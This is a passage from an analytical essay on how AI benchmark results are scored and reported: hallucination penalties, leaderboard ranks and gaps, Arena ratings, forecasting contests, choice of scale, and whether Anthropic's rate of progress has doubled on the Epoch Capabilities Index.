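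At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest penalised score, 4.8, and was one of only three models out of 36 to score above zero. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%, by the company's definition, implies that it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, less than half as many as GPT-5, but ranked above it because its hallucination rate of 26% implies a score of about −6.

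The two orders still differed in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders, on a revised question set that makes the scores incomparable with those at launch:

| Place | Penalised score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 at its "Max" setting, 68% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 at its "Xhigh" setting, 67% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |

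Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. The two would tie if each wrong answer lost about half a point, a penalty that suits a user who would act on an answer only if it had at least roughly a one in three chance of being right. A user who would act on a 25% chance should prefer Fable 5.1, and one who wants better than even odds should prefer Carbon.

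### Objections to penalised scores

That tie illustrates a complaint about penalties, which is that the tester's choice of penalty decides which model wins. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the harm an error does, which varies with the question and the user. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong load limit for a lift. They argue that a test can be fair even with an arbitrary penalty if it states the penalty, because every model can then adjust to it. They add that testers can repeat the test at several penalties. Accuracy is no more neutral, since it sets the penalty at zero.

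This answer works better for comparing models than for predicting what users will see. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of questions with no instruction and almost none when asked to guess, and the first figure is probably closer to ordinary use. If a report gives the right, wrong and declined rates measured without any instruction, readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

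Calibration is a harder problem. A model can't use the penalty rule well to decide when to answer if its confidence is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by declining every question.

This is a reason to penalise errors, since an accuracy table would not have revealed the overconfidence. The test also does not require a model to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues propose checking what they call behavioural calibration by comparing right and wrong answers as the stated threshold changes. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual success, is no substitute, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero.

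A model can also look safe because it declines too many questions, and the hallucination rate is highly vulnerable to this problem. In one 2026 edition of its table, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That rate means the model declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right, but it doesn't show how many the model got right.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones limits the advantage of declining, because a declined question scores zero. Some advantage remained at launch, when, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would have come fourth of 36. The model least willing to answer still attempted 42% of the questions. By autumn 2026 the leaders scored around 50, so a score of zero would be far behind them. How much declining matters also depends on what happens to the unanswered question.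 Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit a system that can pass unanswered questions to a search tool, whereas a person with no other source gets nothing from a refusal.

The weights in a combined score can bring the problem back. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15 of the 100 points in the company's overall index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for a low hallucination rate, the same total as a model that answered every question and got half right.

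## Leaderboard positions and the gaps behind them

Testers usually put scores in a table, and the result people repeat is often a system's rank in it. A rank shows the order of the systems, but not how far apart they are, how good any of them is, or how easily the order might change if someone ran the test again.

The gap between adjacent places on a leaderboard can vary a great deal. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, also scores AI models' forecasts. In one snapshot of its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the third-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 13.68 points and the fourth, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 11.83. The next five models were all within 0.18 points of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 1.85-point gap between third and fourth was therefore about ten times the gap between fourth and ninth.

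### Two results from one summer

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. It was the first AI to do so, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots over the same summer, and the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

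Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question the gap between two forecasters' scores is about 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which corresponds to 60% against 49%.

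Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which makes the result compatible with a modest lead for either side. In the spring the bots trailed by 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

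The Cup adds up each entrant's points over a small number of questions, so one question can change the order. On 20 August, shortly before the end of the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led with 660.6 points, followed by two humans with 620.6 and 587.6 and two more bots with 556.7 and 533.0 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A forecaster could gain the leader's 40-point margin on a single question by giving the true outcome 90% where a rival gave it 60%. By the finish, an AI system had also taken second place. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says luck played a large part in the spring Cup, which had about fifty questions and ended with humans first and second and a bot third.

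Suppose ten people and ten bots of equal skill enter a contest. The chance that bots take both top places is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. Bots finishing first and second is therefore weak evidence that bots are better than people, although it is good evidence that the best bots can compete with people. De Neufville describes the Cups as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring, and so had some reason to make more of the result.

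The two contests also measured different things. The Cup ranks individual entries, and its human entrants are self-selected. Wilson's main comparison pools each team's forecasts. When Wilson ranked the professionals and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. A report that counted places would describe a rapid advance by the bots, even though the team gap narrowed by only about one point per question, a change Wilson finds far too small to be significant (p = 0.784).

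### Who else is in the table

An entrant's rank also depends on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own comparisons, gives the results of bots that Metaculus ran in three Cups. It ranks them both among all entrants and among the regulars, who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Bot's place | All entrants | Regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 | 51 |
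| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 |

From autumn to spring, the bot rose from the top 4.3% of all entrants to the top 2.9%, but among regulars it slipped from the top 55% to the top 61%. Metaculus had switched the bot's model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The number of entrants had also more than doubled, while the number of regulars had grown by less than a third. People who forecast on only a few questions rarely collect enough points to finish high, so adding hundreds of them improves regulars' percentiles among all entrants even if their forecasting doesn't improve.

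The gap depends just as much on which bots a headline means by "AI". Wilson's top ten bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. These bots can include "scaffolding", extra software that leads a model through research and combines several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding added 5 to 11 points per question for the best five bots in autumn 2025. In May 2026, the best model with only a simple prompt trailed the professionals by about 16 points.

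Some leaderboards include a fixed reference point that shows how well the entries perform in absolute terms. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some forecasters the current prediction market price, which is itself a forecast. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The top forecaster on such a leaderboard may therefore have added nothing to the price it was given.

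A published score can also hide the level of performance if its scale changes. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters, a group of people with exceptional forecasting records, lost 4.7 points on ForecastBench's index in four months. Their underlying score had not changed since July 2024, but the index fell because the value used to rescale it rose by 36.9%. Anyone who read the index as a measure of human skill would have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters had got worse.

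On the same index, an AI system called Cassi was one point ahead of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for that lead, so chance could easily explain it. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the two as likely at parity, which fits the evidence better than ranking Cassi first and the superforecasters second.

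### Ratings from pairwise votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the first model's expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

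For a lead of 20 points, the exponent is −0.05 and 10 to that power is 0.891, so visitors would be expected to prefer the higher-rated model in 1/1.891, or about 53%, of comparisons. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions the same. Readers therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether either model's answers are good.

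Confirming a small lead takes many votes. If two models were compared only with each other, a 20-point lead would need about 1,200 votes before the 95% interval excluded a tie, and a five-point lead would need nearly 19,000. Arena's ratings also draw on each model's matches against other models. Arena publishes intervals with its ratings, but news reports usually give only the rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. In one experiment, training on more Arena data raised performance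 on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Choosing the best of several private results can inflate a rating even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 12 points too high on average, which is equivalent to almost two extra wins in every 100 comparisons. In a crowded part of the table, that could raise a model several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings were 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

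Arena replied that every provider may submit models, and that a provider who submits fewer than a rival has not been treated unfairly. It said private testing helps companies learn which variant people prefer. It also objected that a simulation in the paper treated real differences between variants as luck.

Arena is right that choosing a variant people really prefer is ordinary product development. The inflation from luck should also shrink as new votes come in after release, provided that the company releases the variant it tested. Meta did not do this in April 2025. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on Arena, but the version Meta released to the public later placed 32nd. Arena said that Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and changed the rules. More votes for the experimental version would not have corrected the error, because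 it was a different model from the one Meta released.

### First place in NIST's tables

NIST's online table for face verification gives seven rankings, one for each set of photographs. By default, it sorts algorithms by their results on comparing visa photographs with border photographs, and Klare says most people treat this order as the overall ranking. In April 2025, one of the two vendors in the top ten on every set was fifth in the default order, although it had the second-lowest mean error across the seven sets. Klare's employer competes in the table, but anyone can sort by another column and see that the order changes.

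The overall ranking has differed from the rankings in individual categories before. In August 2020 Deep Glint led the verification leaderboard, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. It was third in several categories and no lower than seventh in any. VisionLabs was second overall but first in four categories. A buyer with one kind of photograph rather than many might well have preferred VisionLabs to Deep Glint.

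Vendors can also choose which competitors to rank themselves against. ROC (2025) announced that it was the "#1 Western vendor" in verification with visa and border photographs, and third globally on the same results. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 a new ROC algorithm came fourth on mugshots, fifth on pairs of border photographs and 14th on faces turned well to the side.

IDEMIA Public Security, the company's search rival, said in August 2026 that it ranked first in most of the scenarios in NIST's search test, including all the mugshot searches and the search of visa photographs with border photographs. It did not give its lead over the second-placed vendor in any scenario. On mugshots the lead could be tiny, because the best algorithms of 2023 missed about one search in 1,000. In a trial with as many searches as NIST ran in 2018, a lead of 0.01 percentage points would amount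 to about 15 photographs.

### The case for ranks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt argues that a model's score is specific to one test set, while the order of models often carries over to new data. If he is right, a model's rank can be more informative than its score.

The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Many worried that developers had tuned their models to its test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original method as closely as they could, and tested dozens of existing models on them. These are some of the results:

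| Model | Accuracy and place, original photographs | Accuracy and place, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9%, 1st | 72.2%, 3rd |
| NASNet | 82.5%, 4th | 72.2%, 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3%, 21st | 67.0%, 21st |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1%, 30th | 65.3%, 30th |
| AlexNet | 56.5%, 64th | 44.0%, 64th |

Every model lost between 10 and 13 points, but three of the five kept the same rank. The size of the loss depended on how readily human labellers had agreed that a photograph matched its label. Recht and colleagues built two other versions of the new set from photographs with higher agreement. Average accuracy was about 3 points below the original on one and about 2 points above it on the other, and the order again stayed much the same. A forecast that the best model would get 83% of new photographs right could therefore have been wrong by more than ten points, but a forecast that it would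 beat ResNet-152 would have been correct.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a data set similar in size to ImageNet, but with different categories and much rougher labels. They trained the best-known ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This evidence supports comparing models, but it does not favour reporting ranks over gaps. PNASNet led ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the original photographs and 5.2 on the new ones, and ResNet-152 led AlexNet by 21.8 and 23.0 points respectively. The gaps carried over to the new photographs almost as well as the order did, so readers given only the ranks would have missed information that still held there.

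### Near-ties and averaged tables

The argument for ranks is weakest at the top of the ImageNet table. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the original photographs and tied, to one decimal place, on the new ones. With 10,000 photographs and an accuracy of about 72%, each result has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the test can't show which is better. Most of the attention goes to the top of a leaderboard, where near-ties are common because developers copy whatever works.

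The ImageNet models also had the same training photographs. Chatbots learn from different data, which companies seldom disclose, and some have trained on far more material that resembles a given test than others have. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) studied 61 language models on 24 tests and found that the tests often ranked them differently. The rankings agreed much better after the researchers trained every model on the same material for each test. Hardt's defence is therefore stronger for equally prepared models than for the finished products that most leaderboards compare.

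When a table ranks systems by their average place across several tasks, adding a new system can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose system X beats system Y on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. X leads with an average place of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then system Z enters, coming last on the three tasks X wins and between Y and X on the other two. X's average place becomes 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y takes the lead even though neither system's scores have changed.

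Zhang and Hardt (2024) found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that the more the order of the models differs between tasks in a table, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter the combined ranking. A developer who wants a table to cover many different skills therefore has to accept a less stable ranking.

Averaging error rates instead of places prevents a new entrant from reversing the order of the others, but it gives most of the influence to the hardest task. Klare suggests sorting NIST's verification table by mean error across all seven sets. The lowest miss rate is about 17 times as high for kiosk photographs as for mugshots, so a vendor's mean would rise more if its kiosk miss rate went from 3.4% to 3.7% than if its mugshot miss rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. The new order would depend heavily on the kiosk photographs, while the present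 default depends entirely on the visa and border photographs. A police force that searches only mugshots should sort by the mugshot column instead.

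## Percentage points, error ratios and nines

An average of error rates gives the most weight to the hardest photographs because it measures changes in percentage points. Someone who compared ratios instead would worry more about a doubling of the few errors on mugshots. Anyone reporting how much a system has improved faces the same choice between percentage points and ratios.

NIST compared the best face search software of 2013 and 2018. The gain at rank 1 was about three times the gain at the strict threshold when both are expressed as error ratios, but only about half the gain at the strict threshold when both are expressed in percentage points.

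### Four scales for one change

Reports of progress mostly use one of four scales. If *e* is the error rate:

- Accuracy is 1 − *e*, and its change is a number of percentage points.
- The error ratio is the old error rate divided by the new one.
- Log-odds are ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), which is zero at 50% accuracy, positive above it and negative below.
- Nines are −log₁₀(*e*), so 90% accuracy is one nine and 99% is two.

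The gain in nines is the logarithm of the error ratio, so these two scales always put gains in the same order.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields, supplies a recent pair of scores. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model got 8% right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% with tools. Here is that gain beside the two from NIST:

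| Test | Error rate | Points gained | Error ratio | Log-odds gained | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search, rank 1 | 4.1% to 0.23% | 3.9 | 18 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| Face search, strict threshold | 9.7% to 1.6% | 8.1 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% to 25.8% | 66.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.55 |

The exam gain is the largest in percentage points and the smallest in nines. It is also the largest in log-odds, but the two face search results switch order on that scale. The scales give different weight to different parts of the accuracy range. A rise from 1% to 2% accuracy and a rise from 98% to 99% each add one percentage point and 0.70 to the log-odds. In nines, the first adds 0.004 and the second 0.30.

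The two exam scores also come from different test conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 could use outside software but the early 2025 models could not, which may account for part of the gain. Phan and colleagues had also discarded questions that leading models could already answer, which lowered the first scores. Changing the scale does not correct for either difference.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

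All four scales rank two results on the same test in the same order, but they can give different answers about which of two differences is larger. This matters for claims of acceleration, which compare the latest gain with an earlier one, and claims of convergence, which compare the latest gap between two systems with an earlier gap.

Suppose a system's error rate halves every year:

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy gained | Nines gained | Questions answered per error |
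|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | | | 3.1 |
| 1 | 16% | 16 points | 0.30 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 8 points | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 4 points | 0.30 | 25 |

Progress is slowing if measured by accuracy, steady if measured in nines, and accelerating if measured by questions per error. An analyst who knew only these four error rates could defend any of the three descriptions.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains the problem with a distinction from measurement theory. Ranking systems requires only a scale that puts them in the right order. Saying how much better one system is requires an interval scale, on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. The essay argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. In its example, one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The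 first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better.

If one developer took twelve months to go from 60% to 80% on a test and another took six, the second was faster over that range on every scale, because both started and ended at the same scores. The date on which a system first reached a given score doesn't depend on the scale either. But whether a developer sped up or slowed down between one range of scores and a higher one can depend on the scale.

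### Meek and mighty metrics

Convergence matters to governments because it affects who will have advanced AI. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers with a small fixed budget will catch up with those whose spending on computing power grows exponentially. Even on a fixed budget, a developer benefits from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Its effective compute, which counts those improvements as if they were extra computing power, therefore grows by some factor *a* each year. The richer developer's grows by a larger factor *b*. If both start at *C*₀ and *P* is performance as a function of effective compute, the gap after *t* years is:

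*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks towards zero, after the saying that the meek shall inherit the earth. They call it "mighty" if the gap persists, whether it settles at a constant or keeps growing.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers performance. A quantity that only rises and can't pass a limit must settle at some level, which may be below the limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both approach the same level, and the difference between them vanishes. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must be meek, whatever skill the test measures. (A metric with no limit can be meek too, but in general only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*.)

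The logarithm of 1/error, which is proportional to the number of nines, behaves differently. The derivation starts from a language model's loss *L*, which is roughly −log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a piece of a word).

1. Loss falls as a power of compute, *L* = *AC*^(−*α*), where *A* and *α* are constants.
2. The chance of getting one token right is then about *e*^(−*L*). If an answer needs *T* tokens and each is an independent trial, the chance of a fully correct answer is *e*^(−*LT*).
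3. The error rate is 1 − *e*^(−*LT*), which is close to *LT* when it is small.
4. Taking logarithms gives log(1/error) ≈ *α* log *C* − log(*AT*).

The last term is the same for both developers, so it cancels when we subtract one expression from the other. The gap is *αt* log(*b*/*a*), which grows in proportion to time without limit.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The same scaling exponent implies that adding one more nine, a tenfold cut in the error rate, takes about three million times as much.

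Two hypothetical developers illustrate both results. Each starts with a 40% error rate, which halves every two years for the poorer developer and every year for the richer one.

| Year | Poorer developer's error rate | Richer developer's error rate | Gap in points | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 0.16% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

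The poorer developer would appear to be catching up after year 2 in a report that used accuracy, but falling behind throughout in one that used nines.

The derivation assumes that errors on separate tokens are independent and that loss can fall to zero. The second assumption fails on real tests. If 0.2% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 2.7 nines. Measured nines therefore have an upper limit, so they are meek as well. The gap might persist in the developers' products, but the test could no longer detect it.

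### Opposite policies

The two kinds of metric suggest opposite policies. Export controls on AI chips slow the growth of a rival's effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this can preserve a lead if the capability that matters is unbounded, but only delays the rival from catching up if it is bounded.

The same division affects the control of dangerous capabilities. Once a model can reliably help a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little harm. Many developers would eventually reach that level, so regulators would have to supervise all of them or enforce limits through the hardware. Other harms may keep growing as models improve, such as when an attacker can hit more targets. The strongest systems would then stay with a few rich companies or states. Regulators would have fewer developers to watch, but more reason to worry about the power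 those developers held.

The theorem gives no dates, so it is of limited use in these decisions. The gap on a meek metric first widens and then narrows, and the narrowing may take decades. A government that wants ten years to prepare its defences could reasonably support export controls even if they only cause delay. Fogelson and colleagues also note that some rewards, such as a government contract for the best model, go entirely to the first-placed system. The richer developer could keep winning those even as its lead shrinks every year.

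### Tests near their ceiling

Many tests are already close to their upper limits. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the point where statistics can't separate the top models and scores are close to the best observed. Its measure is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between first and fifth place divided by the gap's standard error. The result is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. Benchmarks built by experts took longer to saturate, but keeping the test questions private made little difference.

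The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice. When Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests don't dominate. If the top model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%, this method gives an index of about 0.64, which counts as moderate saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero, because a three-point gap on such a large test is far too big to be luck. When the researchers tried the full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much stronger than the evidence that nearly half are saturated.

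Switching from accuracy to nines makes small differences near 100% accuracy look bigger, but it adds no information. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that scores 99.0% makes ten errors and one that scores 99.5% makes five. The second model has half the error rate, a gain of 0.3 nines. But if two equally good models make 15 errors between them, the split will be ten to five or more uneven about 30% of the time.

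### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow progress after single tests saturate, Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, together with a slope *s* that describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is:

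1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of the score equal *s*(*C* − *D*), so the index is a log-odds scale fitted to many tests at once. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% corresponds to one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% corresponds to two. Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about need not rise linearly with it. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, a measure of the length of task a model can complete. If that held, a developer gaining 15 points a year would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in the first year and to 64-hour tasks in the second.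 The yearly gain in hours would rise from 7 to 56 while the gain in points stayed the same.

### Whether Anthropic's pace doubled

The question of equal units became important in November 2026, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported on progress at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around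 twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

The index was only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the doubling mainly through the index.

Several choices other than the unit affect the estimate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data points also fit a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one.

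Anthropic's later models are better than its earlier ones at the tests in the index whatever the units, but the doubling in their rate of improvement depends on the units. The recent trend was about 29 points a year, so a doubling implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If a point above the October 2025 level represented only about half as much improvement as a point below it, there would have been no acceleration.

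The S-shaped curve in the index's formula could be one source of such a distortion. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. According to the essay, this is a fairly minor problem because the broad shape of the chart would stay much the same.

Changes in the tests are more serious. The essay finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that most of them test mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning, which newer models are especially good at. It suggests that these benchmarks may explain an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40%, six months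 later. For this comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used the logarithm of the time horizon, because the time horizon itself curves upwards even when its growth rate is constant.

The same explanation works less well for the later speed-up. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the earlier acceleration. A second change in the tests would have to explain the difference between that baseline and the year from October 2025. Such a change is possible. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, describes Anthropic's version as mostly internal benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it leans more towards coding and agents than Epoch AI's version does. If Anthropic's models improved fastest at coding, an index made mainly of coding tests would have risen faster than a broader one.

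One number may not represent all of a model's abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single general factor could explain. The share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. The first group had eight models and the second only four, so this is weak evidence of a real change. But if abilities are diverging, how fast any combined index rises will depend more and more on which tests it includes.

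### What would justify equal units

Differently spaced scales can fit the benchmark scores equally well, so a better fit would not show which spacing is right. That requires linking the units to something outside the tests, and computing power is the best candidate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If that holds along the whole scale, each point represents the same multiplication of effective compute, and "twice as fast" means effective compute is growing at twice its earlier exponential rate.

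Researchers could test this by training models with identical methods but different, known amounts of compute, then checking whether ten times the compute adds as many points at the top of the index as lower down. A positive result would justify using the index to measure effective compute, but would provide little evidence about usefulness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from index scores with those that companies reported from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

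Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as effective compute and infers from the doubling in the pace of progress how much research has sped up. Extra training compute supplies part of the progress, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by 2 to 3. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model the speed-up in researchers' labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. These steps magnify an error in the units. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast and labour to be nine times as productive. If the overall pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level, those figures fall to 1.8 and about 3.2.

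A safety commitment can also depend on the units. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that is crossed when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A doubling of pace has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for measuring progress, and METR used an index that Anthropic maintains.

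### Letting the use decide

A defender of these measures could reply that practical use often determines the right scale. If every error does the same harm, percentage points are the right unit because total harm is proportional to the error rate. A licence office that makes a million searches for enrolled people would avoid 81,000 misses with the gain at NIST's strict threshold, while investigators who make as many searches would avoid about 39,000 with the rank-1 gain. If a miss did the same harm in both places, the strict-threshold gain would be worth about twice as much, despite its smaller ratio.

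Nines suit a user whose workload keeps growing. If a company can tolerate 100 serious errors a year, it can process 10,000 cases at a 1% error rate, and ten times as many with each additional nine. If each tenfold expansion is worth about the same to the company, so is each nine. For scientific discovery, the success rate may matter more, because a system that solves 2% of important open problems makes twice as many discoveries as one that solves 1%.

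The harm an error does can also change as systems improve. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves less often but can do more damage when it does. If the rate of misbehaviour halves while the harm from each incident triples, the expected harm rises by 50%.

The reply works for a user who can state these costs, but not for a general index, whose readers include licence offices, software companies and governments with quite different costs. They can all use the index to see which model is ahead, but each would need a different scale to decide whether progress had doubled in a way that mattered to them.

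## All-or-nothing scoring and repeated attempts

A tester may give credit for each correct step of a task, or only for tasks completed without mistakes. A tester may also let a system try each task several times, and count either the tasks it solved at least once or only those it solved every time. These decisions can produce very different figures from the same performance.

### Two formulas

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens on the other steps. Two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *k* steps all succeed with probability:

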